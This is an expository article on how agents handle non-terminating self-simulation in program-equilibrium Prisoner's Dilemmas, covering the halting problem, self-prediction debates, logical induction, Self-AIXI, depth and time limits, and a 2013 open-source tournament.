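# How an agent should act when reasoning about itself does not terminate

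## Why can reasoning about oneself go on forever?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. Most textbook models put the agent outside the world it acts on, much as a player sits outside a video game, so it can compare its options without thinking about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems with such models, points out that a real agent is part of the world it tries to predict. That world may also contain copies of the agent, or other agents trying to predict it. To work out what will happen, the agent has to work out what it will do, which it has not yet decided.

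An agent that is a program can try to find out what it will do by running a copy of itself and looking at the result. This is called self-simulation, and the term also covers a copy that runs inside a simulation of somebody else. Sometimes the run never returns an answer, which is called non-termination. Every real agent also has a limited budget of time, steps or memory, and an answer that arrives after the budget runs out is useless. The agent's default action is what it does if no answer comes in time. Which default makes sense depends partly on why no answer came, and there is more than one possible reason.

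### A game between programs

Much of the theory uses a setting called the program game, usually built on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the dilemma in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two strangers each choose between taking one dollar and giving the other person three. Giving is cooperation and taking is defection, which produces these payoffs (the first player's comes first):

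| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays one dollar more whatever the other player does. It pays $4 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if the other player defects. So two players who care only about their own money both defect and get $1 each, although they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

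In the program game, each player submits a program to make this choice. The program receives the other program's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, writes A(B) for the action that program A takes when its input is the code of program B. The payoffs depend on A(B) and B(A).

Access to the opponent's code makes cooperation possible. In the 1980s R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard independently found a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both earn 3, and neither gains by switching, because any other program meets defection and earns at most 1. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call this program CliqueBot. It always halts,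 because comparing two texts takes a finite number of steps. But it is very brittle, because it checks how the opponent's program is written rather than how it behaves. One extra space in one of the two programs makes two CliqueBots defect against each other.

### Two programs that each run the other

The natural improvement is to look at the opponent's behaviour. A FairBot is a program that cooperates if it finds that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. A naive FairBot simulates its opponent by running the opponent's program on its own source code, then copies the output.

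Against simple opponents this works well. If the opponent always cooperates, the simulation returns "cooperate" at once, and the naive FairBot cooperates. If the opponent always defects, it defects. Now let both players submit a naive FairBot, A and B, and follow the calls:

1. The game starts A(B). Its first instruction is to run B(A).
2. B(A) starts. Its first instruction is to run A(B).
3. A(B) starts again, this time as a simulation inside a simulation. Its first instruction is to run B(A).
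4. B(A) starts again, and so on.

No call ever reaches its second instruction, which copies the result, because each call waits for the one below it and there is no lowest call. Arithmetic shows that a faster computer would not help. If A(B) takes *a* steps and B(A) takes *b*, then *a* ≥ *b* + 1 and *b* ≥ *a* + 1, because each run contains the whole of the other plus at least one step of its own. It follows that *a* ≥ *a* + 2, which no finite number satisfies. The same problem arises for a single agent that runs a complete copy of itself before deciding, since that requires *a* ≥ *a* + 1.

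The programs would satisfy the rule "do what the other does" if both cooperated or if both defected, but the computation reaches neither outcome.

The regress arises only when two or more programs simulate each other. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the naive program, "run the other program and copy it", would work if the players moved in turn, because the second player would know what the first had submitted and have every reason to submit a program that cooperates. The regress gets worse with more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, one call leads to two, then four, then eight. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes "a hydra of simulations" of this kind, which can arise even among programs that sometimes stop at random without simulating anybody.

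### Having one's own source code is not the obstacle

The trouble might seem to start earlier, with the instruction to run the opponent "on one's own source code", since it is unclear how a program can contain its own complete text. Sipser's lecture *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the worry with a factory. A car factory has to be more complicated than a car, since it contains robots and tools as well as the instructions for the car. By the same reasoning, a factory that makes factories would have to be more complicated than itself. Likewise, a program that stored its full text in a table would be longer than the table, so the text would not fit.

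The solution is to build the program in two parts. The first part stores the text of the second and prints it. The second part takes any text, works out which program would have printed it, and joins the two together. Here the program that printed the text is the first part, so the result is the complete program. The second part doesn't store the first, so nothing has to contain itself. Sipser gives an English version, in which the instruction "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes" is followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who carries out the instruction produces an exact copy of both the instruction and the quotation. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine.

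By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, for any program T that takes two inputs, there is a program R that, given an input *w*, does exactly what T does when given *w* and the text of R. A programmer can therefore write a program that obtains its own source code in any ordinary programming language. Writers on program games often skip the construction and give every program its own text; Oesterheld notes that the results are the same either way.

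So a naive FairBot can get its own code in a finite number of steps. Finding out what the program will do requires running the code or reasoning about it, and only that step can go on forever.

### No general test for halting

An agent can check in advance whether some simulations will finish, and run only those that will, but no test works for all simulations. Strachey (1965) gives a short proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Suppose a program T could examine any program and always answer correctly, returning "True" if the program halts and "False" if it does not. We could then write a program P that obtains its own code and runs T on it. If T returns "True", P loops forever, and if T returns "False", P stops. Either way T is wrong about P, so T cannot exist.

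Every program either halts or does not, so Strachey's function T exists by definition, but no program computes it. Strachey concluded that "the function T cannot exist", which goes slightly too far. A correspondent named ApSimon objected that same year, and egdaylight agrees with the objection in a later commentary on the exchange. An agent's own reasoning likewise either ends or does not, but there is no general method of finding out which.

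P is a contrarian program that obtains a prediction about itself and then does the opposite. This trick works on predictions of any behaviour. Sipser's lecture slides, *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* (MIT OpenCourseWare), use it to show that no program can always tell whether a given machine will accept a given input. In the program game, one could build a program that runs a predictor on its own code, defects if the prediction is "cooperate", and cooperates if the prediction is "defect". A predictor that always returns a prediction will be wrong about the contrarian built around it.

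The theorem rules out a single test that is right about every program, but not tests that are right about many. Two naive FairBots are an easy case. A checker that keeps a list of unfinished calls would detect, by the third call at the latest, that A(B) is waiting for A(B), and could report that the run will never finish. But this checker fails if each program adds a blank line to its own code before passing it on, because then no call exactly repeats an earlier one. A better checker would ignore blank lines, but somebody could then disguise the repetition another way. Strachey's argument shows that any checker that never makes a mistake will leave some programs undecided.

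### Four ways to end up without an answer

The naive FairBots and the contrarian program fail for different reasons, and two other failures differ from both, so calling all of this "getting stuck in a loop" would hide the differences.

In an endless regress, each computation waits for the result of another just like it. The two FairBots are the standard example. Consistent answers exist, but the chain of calls has nowhere to stop. If one call in the chain returned "cooperate" without running a simulation, every call above it would return "cooperate" too.

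A contradiction with one's own prediction leaves nothing consistent to find. If the predictor is a program that always returns something, nothing even runs forever: the contrarian halts promptly, and the forecast is false. If the predictor is one that never makes a false forecast, it can only remain silent. More computing power changes nothing, because "cooperate" and "defect" are both wrong. (Reflective oracles, a theoretical device, escape by randomising their answers.)

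Reasoning about oneself can also go on forever when it involves an unbounded search for a proof that does not exist. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides describe a machine that goes through every possible proof in order, looking for a proof that the machine itself will never accept the input 0. If it finds one, it accepts. Suppose such a proof existed. The machine would find it and accept, so the proved statement would be false, which is impossible in a sound system of logic. So there is no proof, and the machine searches forever without accepting, which makes the statement true. The machine needs its own code to state the claim, but it never runs a copy of itself. Each check is quick, but the search never ends because there are infinitely many possible proofs to check.

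Much simpler cases produce the same failure. A FairBot that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates will search forever if the opponent always defects. No sound system can prove the false claim that this opponent cooperates, even though reading the opponent's code would show that it defects. Oesterheld points out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement is provable, so the rule "cooperate if a proof exists, otherwise defect" is not a program in the usual sense. FairBot can reach the "otherwise" step only if someone limits the length of the proofs it considers.

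Finally, a computation may be certain to finish but still finish too late, even if nothing about it is circular, contradictory or infinite. For example, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 binary digits, so searching them all at a billion strings per second would take about 80 trillion years.

The impossibility proof does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memories are finite. A deterministic machine with finitely many internal states must either halt or return to an earlier state, so in principle one could find out whether it halts by waiting for a repetition. But a machine with only a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 states, a number about 300,000 digits long, so the wait could be too long to be of any practical use.

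### Waiting is also an action

After a million steps without a result, an agent knows only that its computation takes more than a million steps. The computation could be a regress, a hopeless search, or one that will finish on the next step. Running a program can show that it halts, but cannot on its own show that it never will.

There is also no general formula for how long to wait. Suppose a formula gave, for every program, a number of steps after which the program, if still running, would never stop. Anyone could then test whether any program halts by running it for that many steps, but Strachey's argument rules out such a test. In particular cases, the agent may notice a repeated call or find a proof that the computation ends. Otherwise, it cannot tell a slow computation from an endless one.

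In mathematics, it need not matter much if a program never halts, because a theory can leave the result undefined. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome of their game undefined if the programs do not halt against each other, and they restrict the more general programs they consider so that none can gain by deliberately failing to halt. But the world keeps changing while a physical machine computes, so delaying an output has consequences, as any other move does. A chess player whose clock runs out normally loses the game, however promising the move they were considering.

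People who run such games in practice have to decide how to treat a program that doesn't halt. Filan took part in a tournament of programs that read each other's code, in which the organisers disqualified any program that ran for too long. Oesterheld assumes either that programs always halt or that the rules assign a fixed outcome, such as defection, when one doesn't. Two naive FairBots get 1 each if failing to halt counts as defection, which is what they would get without reading any code, and 3 each if it counts as cooperation.

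## How much of its own behaviour can a limited agent predict?

If the rules count an agent that has not answered by the deadline as answering "no", every agent has a definite answer, and running its program until the deadline will always reveal it. The halting problem therefore no longer prevents prediction. But this prediction arrives no earlier than the answer, and an agent that wants to plan around its own behaviour needs it sooner.

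### The contrarian with a deadline

Suppose every agent must answer yes or no within a million steps, and silence counts as "no". Someone offers a predictor that accepts any agent's program, never takes more than 900,000 steps, and is always right. A contrarian program with a clock shows that no such predictor can exist:

1. The contrarian obtains its own source code, which takes, say, 1,000 steps.
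2. It runs the predictor on that code, and has a prediction by step 901,000 at the latest.
3. It outputs the opposite, which takes a few steps more.
4. The deadline has not passed, so the answer counts and the prediction is false.

So no predictor this fast is always right. The sure method can always be right because it is slower. When the contrarian uses it on itself, the simulation is still running at step 1,000,000, so the contrarian gives no answer, which counts as "no". An observer with more time can let the simulation finish and correctly report "no", but only because the contrarian ran out of time and the default applied.

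Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives the general form, using a technique that Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. He numbers all the deciders and all the questions, and sets up a table with a row for each decider and a column for each question. An entry is 1 if the decider says yes within its time limit T, and 0 otherwise. He then defines g(k) as the opposite of the entry in row k, column k. If a program could work out any given entry within time T, then g would also be a decider that finishes within time T (ignoring the small amount of time needed to reverse an answer), so it would have its own row. The entry in row g, column g would then have to equal g(g), which is defined as the opposite of that entry. So no program can work out every entry within that limit. Hartmanis and Stearns also showed that a program allowed time proportional to T² can compute g.

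Lloyd's theorem says that a general method, one that works for every decider, must take longer than T "for some decisions". Many particular agents are still easy to predict. A thermostat has two internal states, and anyone who knows the temperature and the setting knows what it will do. Lloyd also recalls lunches at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length, feel that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order without simulating his brain.

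Lloyd then concludes that a decider cannot know its decision in advance "without effectively simulating the entire decision making process", and that this explains why people feel free. The theorem doesn't support that, because it only rules out a shortcut that works for all programs. If a program adds up a million numbers and then answers "yes" whatever the total, anyone who reads the code can skip the sum. Running a complete copy of oneself takes at least as much computation as deciding, but a prediction doesn't always need a complete copy.

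### Can the predictor and the predicted both have enough time?

Philosophers had argued about a human version of this contest in the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they get. This person knows everything the predictor knows about them, and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If the predictor's information implied that the person would pick a certain option, the person would work this out and pick another. So the information either implies something false or implies nothing about the choice.

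Keeping the prediction secret does not help, because the person can reconstruct it. The predictor also cannot allow for the person's contrariness by reversing its first prediction, because the person will reconstruct the reversed one. Scriven noted that reconstructing the prediction and acting against it is better than choosing at random, since a random choice among *n* options still leaves the predictor a 1 in *n* chance of being right. He concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows.

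In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out that the argument works only if both sides finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that this predictor was too slow. If the person (the paper's "avoider") runs out of time, they never learn the prediction and cannot defy it. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven had assumed that some pair of amounts would be enough for both. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it.

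The premise is false when each side works by reproducing the other's whole calculation, because each would have to run longer than the other, as with the two naive FairBots. The side with more computing time succeeds, so the predictor can foresee what the avoider will do only if it has more time than the avoider.

For every predictor, then, there can be an avoider it fails to predict, and for every avoider there can be a predictor that succeeds. But Scriven needed a single avoider who defeats all predictors. Lewis and Richardson considered an avoider with no limit on calculation, who could outlast any limited predictor. But if avoiders can be unlimited, so can predictors, and when an unlimited avoider faces an unlimited predictor, neither ever finishes calculating.

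An agent is worse placed to predict its own behaviour than an outside predictor, which can always get a faster computer. The agent's forecast and its decision draw on the same computing resources, so it can't have more computing power than the system it is predicting.

### Can an agent give odds on what it is about to do?

A rough estimate, such as "I will probably say yes", could take much less computation than an exact forecast. Some philosophers deny that even an estimate makes sense while the agent is still deciding. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The weak thesis is that an agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing between. The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, is that the agent assigns them no probabilities at all.

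A common way to evaluate an act A is to calculate the probability of each result B given A, which is P(B and A) divided by P(A). If the agent is certain that it will not do A, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knows its own behaviour therefore cannot use this formula to compare its options.

Spohn uses betting to argue for the strong thesis. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the bets they find fair. If $10 is a fair price for a bet that pays $15, the probability is 10/15, or two thirds. Now suppose an agent values option B at $4 more than option A, and someone offers it a bet that it will do A. If the bet costs $10 and pays $15, the agent should take it and do A, because the $5 gain is more than the $4 it loses by giving up B. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, the odds are the same, but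 the gain is only $2, so the agent should refuse. Its willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so no betting rate can serve as its probability of doing A.

Rabinowicz replies that the agent should take the $10 bet only if it is sure it will then do A, and being sure of that is already a confident prediction of its own act. He accepts that bets cannot measure these probabilities, because offering the bet changes the agent's reasons. But just as water still has a temperature when the thermometer warms it and spoils the reading, he sees no reason to conclude that the probabilities don't exist.

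Levi's argument starts with an agent that prefers A to B. If it can also bet on A, it will do A and take the bet at any price up to the full prize, since it controls whether it wins. Its betting rate for A is therefore 1, which means it is certain that it will do A. But for Levi, an act that the agent is certain it won't do is not an option. Only the best act is left, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together does not mean being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but will not want to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes.

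Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answered that his agent controls both the act and the bet, so it has no such doubt. He thought probabilities for one's own options were useless in deliberation, though not contradictory, and that using them to calculate expected values would leave no role for rational choice.

The objection that an agent's estimates of its own choices are useless matters most when the agent has a limited computing budget, and Rabinowicz answers it well. The agent can spend less time examining an option that looks unattractive and that it thinks it is unlikely to choose, so the estimate helps it decide how to use its computing time. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* also rejects the strong thesis and suggests many other uses for such estimates.

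Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that agents need beliefs about their own decisions in order to see themselves as in control. Unusually, these beliefs make themselves true. As the case for an act A gets stronger, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and when it is certain, it has decided. Joyce holds that it is always bad reasoning to infer "I should do A" from "I am likely to do A". Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think Joyce and his opponents mostly disagree about words. What Joyce calls a belief about one's decision, his opponents would call an intention that is still forming. On both accounts, an agent deciding what to do may set aside evidence about what it is likely to do.

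*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) argues that an agent can be certain of what it will do and still have a decision to make. Suppose a close friend, whose judgement you trust completely, is sure that you will adopt a child. You are now certain that you will adopt, but you haven't decided to, because you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, your confidence in the forecast can only grow. By contrast, if you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, and nothing you do can change that, the outcome is uncertain but you have nothing to decide. A decision is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it, whether or not the outcome is certain.

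Hieronymi's examples work because the person has no wish to defy the forecast, so they do not apply to the contrarian. For other agents, the objections to keeping estimates of their own behaviour look weak. Such an agent must not treat an estimate as a reason to act, and if it evaluates acts with the formula above, it must keep every option's probability above zero.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about coins and weather, but not about what a known program will output. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A program's output is a mathematical fact, and a true mathematical statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. So an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the output as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it had never run the program.

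Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, built an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements like these and revises them every "day", while a slow theorem prover works in the background. They treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means that the algorithm will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking a limited amount. (Efficient here means that the time the strategy needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the day number.)

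For example, suppose the algorithm kept charging 30 cents for shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", for larger and larger *n*. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold one share a day would make about 20 cents a day on average. To stop this, the price has to move towards 10 cents. The algorithm ends up with sensible odds on digits it has no time to compute.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three results about halting, each for a long list of programs that a simple rule generates:

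- If every program on the list halts, the probability that the *n*th program halts, as judged on day *n*, approaches 1. This holds even if the programs take far longer to run than the inductor has had to think.
- If every program on the list provably runs forever, that probability approaches 0.
- If every program runs forever but there may be no proof of it, the probability that the *n*th program halts within a given time limit approaches 0. The limit can grow with *n* as fast as any computable function.

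The last result is the most useful for an agent waiting for an answer. The inductor might never become sure that the programs run forever, but it learns not to expect them to finish within any time limit it could compute. This is consistent with Strachey's proof that no program can test for halting, because an inductor gives probabilities and can be wrong about any particular program.

When programs are built to contradict a logical inductor's forecasts, its probabilities for them approach 50%. Suppose each day's program defects if the inductor's probability that day that it will defect is below 50%, and cooperates otherwise. If the probability stayed well below 50%, the programs would all defect, and traders would make money by buying shares in defection. If it stayed well above, the programs would all cooperate, and traders would make money by selling those shares. Each program still either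 defects or cooperates, but a forecast near 50% doesn't indicate which.

The algorithm can run on an ordinary computer, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor, so an agent that must decide today has no assurance that its current probability is reliable.

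### Self-AIXI

Logical induction looks for patterns in mathematics to estimate what a program will do. An agent can also look for patterns in its own past behaviour. Catt and colleagues used this idea in Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI they proposed in 2023. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, and no computer can run it exactly. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and searches all possible future actions for the plan with the highest expected reward.

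Self-AIXI replaces the search with a prediction of its own later actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that the agent keeps a collection of candidate policies, which are rules for how an agent might behave, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. Suppose two candidates have equal weight, and the agent does something to which one gave a probability of 90% and the other 30%. The weights become 75% and 25%. If the same thing happens again, they become 90% and 10%. To choose its next action, the agent estimates the total reward for each option, assuming it does that now and then behaves as the weighted candidates predict. It picks the action with the highest estimate, then updates the weights, using that choice as new evidence about what kind of agent it is.

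The agent never runs its own program, so there is no regress. It relies only on forecasts of its later actions, and Levi did not object to those. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to how people plan for the future without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

With 10 possible actions and 20 steps to plan, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions, but Self-AIXI compares only the 10 actions it could take next. For each comparison, it still averages over all the candidate environments and policies. If these include every computable one, no computer can calculate the average exactly.

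Catt and colleagues aimed to show that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as possible. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), their proof relies on unjustified assumptions, as Wyeth had noted in 2025. To fix this, the 2026 paper makes the agent act at random with a small probability ε, and shows that its long-run performance comes within ε of the best possible. Random actions help because an agent may never find out that it has underrated an option if it never tries that option. They also keep the probability of every option above zero, which avoids the 0/0 problem. However, the agent keeps making some moves it has no reason to make.

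The predictions can also fail if the truth is not among the candidates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name, a "grain of truth", for the requirement that the candidates include the truth. This requirement is hard to meet when agents predict themselves and each other. An agent that averages over all computable policies is not itself computable, so its own policy is missing from its list. Both this paper and the one on grains of truth avoid this problem by using reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

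When the requirement is met, Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents' predictions of themselves and each other become consistent. Each agent uses a single model to predict both its own actions and what it will observe, so it can use what it learns about itself to predict others. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The two can then both cooperate without either simulating the other. Meulemans and colleagues see a parallel with current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and observations together. However, the guarantee of consistency applies only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers.

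## What happens if the agent stops itself after a fixed time?

Self-AIXI avoids the regress by predicting its later actions instead of simulating its own program. A simpler remedy is to let the agent simulate itself up to a time limit, then take its default action if it reaches that limit.

### A fixed number of levels

One kind of limit counts how many simulations sit inside one another. A depth-limited FairBot receives a number, its depth, along with the opponent's code. At depth 0 it returns a default action *d* without looking at the opponent. At any other depth it simulates the opponent at one level less and copies the result. Suppose A and B are both programs of this kind, and the game starts them at depth 3. A's run goes as follows:

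1. A at depth 3 runs B at depth 2.
2. B at depth 2 runs A at depth 1.
3. A at depth 1 runs B at depth 0.
4. B at depth 0 returns *d*, and each program above it copies *d*.

B's run is the same with the names swapped, so B also returns *d*. If *a*(*n*) and *b*(*n*) are the two programs' actions at depth *n*, then *a*(*n*) = *b*(*n* − 1) and *b*(*n*) = *a*(*n* − 1). Since *a*(0) = *b*(0) = *d*, the simulations only pass the default up from depth 0, and both programs return *d* at any starting depth. Starting at a depth of a million would take far longer and give the same answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the players get $3 each if *d* is "cooperate" and $1 each if *d* is "defect".

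Against other opponents, the simulation can affect the outcome. The FairBot needs only one level of simulation to discover that an opponent always defects, and it then defects too, whatever its default.

When the two defaults differ, which program gets the higher payoff depends on whether the depth limit is odd or even. Suppose A's default is to cooperate and B's is to defect. With a depth limit of 3, A's run ends at B's default, so A defects, while B's run ends at A's default, so B cooperates. A gets $4 and B gets nothing. With a limit of 4, each run ends at the program's own default, so A cooperates and B defects, and the payoffs swap.

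A default of "cooperate" therefore looks attractive when both players use it, but it isn't stable, because a program can use the depth number to tell the real run from a simulation. Either player could switch to a program that cooperates at depths 0 to 2 and defects at depth 3. The FairBot would simulate this program at depth 2, where it cooperates, and so would cooperate too. The program would then defect in the real run, at depth 3, and the player who switched would collect $4.

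Leaving out the number does not solve this problem. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 post about programs that read each other's code, considers a program that tests its opponent by running it once against a program that always cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in the test, the tester cooperates with it. The test finishes quickly, but the opponent can read the code of whatever program it faces, so it can cooperate with the simple program and defect against the tester. The post concludes that "any test run against a naive strategy can be spotted".

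A player can make the real run harder to spot by choosing the depth at random before submitting. Oesterheld described such a scheme to Filan. The player picks from a ladder of programs: the lowest always cooperates, the next cooperates with opponents that cooperate with the lowest, and so on. An opponent that meets the lowest program might like to defect against it, but the meeting could be a simulation that a higher program is running as a test. (A program can also make the random choice itself, by stopping early with a small probability at each level.)

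### Clocks inside clocks

Limiting the number of levels works only if every program follows the limit, and even then a program can run for a year on a single level. The program running a simulation can enforce a time limit by interrupting the simulation, whether or not the simulated program follows the limit.

The interruption has to come from outside the agent's reasoning. In 2013, before a tournament that gave each program 10 seconds, one participant suggested a program that would simulate its opponent repeatedly for 9.5 seconds, then play whichever action came up more often. The program checked the time between simulations. When two such programs meet, neither finishes its first simulation, so neither checks the time. The participant soon withdrew the idea.

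The limits also have to shrink from one level to the next. Suppose A has 10 seconds and gives its simulation of B 10 seconds as well. The simulation starts slightly later than A did, so A's time runs out first. The same holds at every level below, so no program gets to use its default, and the outcome depends on how the organisers of the game treat a program that gives no answer.

Halving the budget at each level fixes this. Suppose each program gives its simulation half the time it received, and returns its default at once if it received less than 0.05 seconds. When two such programs meet, the budgets in seconds are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04. The ninth program returns its default, and the eight above it copy that answer. If starting a simulation takes a thousandth of a second, the real program has its answer in about a hundredth of a second, and nearly all of its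 10 seconds go unused.

This clock acts as a depth limit of 8. Starting with 20 seconds would allow one more level, so if the programs had different defaults, doubling the time would switch which one cooperates and which one defects.

The share of its time that A spends simulating B matters more when B's own calculations are slow. Suppose B does 6 seconds of ordinary calculation and then cooperates. If A gives the simulation half of its 10 seconds, it cuts B off at 5 seconds and has to use its default. If A gives it 90%, it gets the right answer with 4 seconds to spare. In general, though, A is simulating a version of B that has less time than the real one, and the two may act differently.

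Measuring the time is itself difficult. The organiser of the 2013 tournament, Alex Mennen, first tried a timer that took about 18 seconds to stop a program stuck in an infinite loop. Another participant pointed out that the programs would start their own timers inside nested simulations, and that the organiser's timer would have to compete with all of them for the processor.

Counting steps of computation instead of seconds avoids this. In a comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a reader proposes giving each program a fixed allowance of steps, or "gas", at the start of the game. A program that simulates another has to give it part of its own gas, and the simulated program can pass on part of what it receives.

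Every step, including those in simulations, uses gas from the original allowance, so a program that starts with a million steps can never cause more than a million. This also limits the branching when three programs each simulate both of the others. If each program gives 40% of its gas to each of its two simulations, the first level gets 400,000 steps per simulation, the next 160,000, and the next 64,000. The simulations still multiply, but they soon have too little gas to start more. Counting steps also gives the same result on slow and fast computers. The program still needs a default, since it can run out of gas just as it can run out of time.

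### The 2013 tournament

Mennen announced the tournament on the discussion site LessWrong on 7 June 2013, according to *Open Source Game Theory*, the site's index of posts on the subject. Entrants wrote programs in the language Scheme. Each program played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other program. It received its opponent's source code as input and had 10 seconds to return "C" or "D". Programs could use random numbers and clocks but could not read files, so a program that needed its own code had to reconstruct it the way a quine does. The winner would get half a bitcoin, worth about $50 at the time.

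Any other result, such as a crash or a timeout, counted as a failure. A program that failed got the points it would have earned by cooperating. Its opponent got the points it would have earned if the failed program had defected. Mutual defection was worth 1 point each, and cooperating with a defector was worth 0. So if one program defected and the other timed out, the first got 1 and the second got 0. If both timed out, both got 0, so two naive FairBots would have done worse than two programs that always defect.

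Mennen chose the rule so that no program would gain from failing or from making its opponent fail. A program that fails always gets less than it would have by defecting, and one that makes its opponent fail gets no more than if the opponent had defected.

One commenter objected that this reasoning covers only a program's own points, while a tournament ranks programs against each other. If an opponent is going to defect anyway, making it time out turns a 1–1 result into 1–0. Mennen replied that one point would matter little with many entries, and that a program that studies its opponent closely enough to be made to time out is probably looking for a way to cooperate. The commenter thought the points could still add up if every clever entrant used the same tactic.

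The tournament had 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Each pair met only once, so luck mattered a lot. A participant later reran the whole tournament 100 times, which took a day.

| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, defecting about 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Random, half and half | 38 | 32.03 |
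| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, half and half | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone in the official round | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Defected against nearly everyone, after a delay | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three entrants | Always cooperated | 24, 28, 26 | 26.12, 26.06, 26.10 |

The last row shows roughly how much luck was involved. Three programs that behaved identically finished up to 4 points apart in the official round, but their averages over the reruns differ by only 0.06. Sy's official lead of 6 points over Quinn is therefore weak evidence that Sy's program was better, and Quinn led by about 2 points in the reruns.

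Programs that tried to simulate their opponents had trouble. One entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code, and finished with 25 points. Opponents exploited the depth limits of others. The entrant BloodyShrimp submitted a program that simulated its opponent to a small fixed depth and recorded the length of the opponent's code. If the length changed during the simulations, the opponent was probably passing on an altered copy of itself, so the program defected. BloodyShrimp credited this trick with many successful defections against cooperators and some rounds of mutual defection. The program averaged 34.37 in the reruns, fourth overall.

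Another entrant, wubbles, announced in advance that their program would cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. This is the one-level test that the 2026 post later considered. Wubbles kept the code secret, and another participant guessed that the real program would do the opposite.

### Waiting nine seconds

Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators. Against every other opponent it waited 9 seconds and then defected.

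Quinn's program waited long enough that any opponent simulating it twice would time out, but it still finished within its own 10-second limit. HonoreDB's entry, for example, began by simulating its opponent twice against a disguised program that always defects. Simulating Quinn's program twice takes at least 18 seconds, so HonoreDB's entry timed out and scored 0.

Quinn reasoned that anyone who ran the program twice would see that it defects, and would defect in return. Quinn would then get 1 point whatever happened, and might as well deprive the opponent of a point. The commenter had warned Mennen about this same tactic. Quinn had also heard that some entrants might delete the delays from an opponent's code before running it, and added a few lines to mislead them. Nobody had actually tried to delete the delays.

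The high average in the reruns does not show that the delay worked. Under Mennen's rule, Quinn got 1 point whether an opponent defected or timed out, so the delay could lower a rival's score but could not directly raise Quinn's. The delay may even have lowered Quinn's score. HonoreDB's entry timed out against Quinn but cooperated with selbram's entry, which defected against everybody in the official round. Quinn later noticed this and admitted that the assumption behind the delay might have been wrong.

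A more likely explanation is that defecting scored well against this set of opponents. Three of them always cooperated, and several more chose at random and so could not punish a defector. Selbram's average of 36.15, less than a point below Quinn's, fits this explanation. Separating the two effects would require rerunning Quinn's program without the delay.

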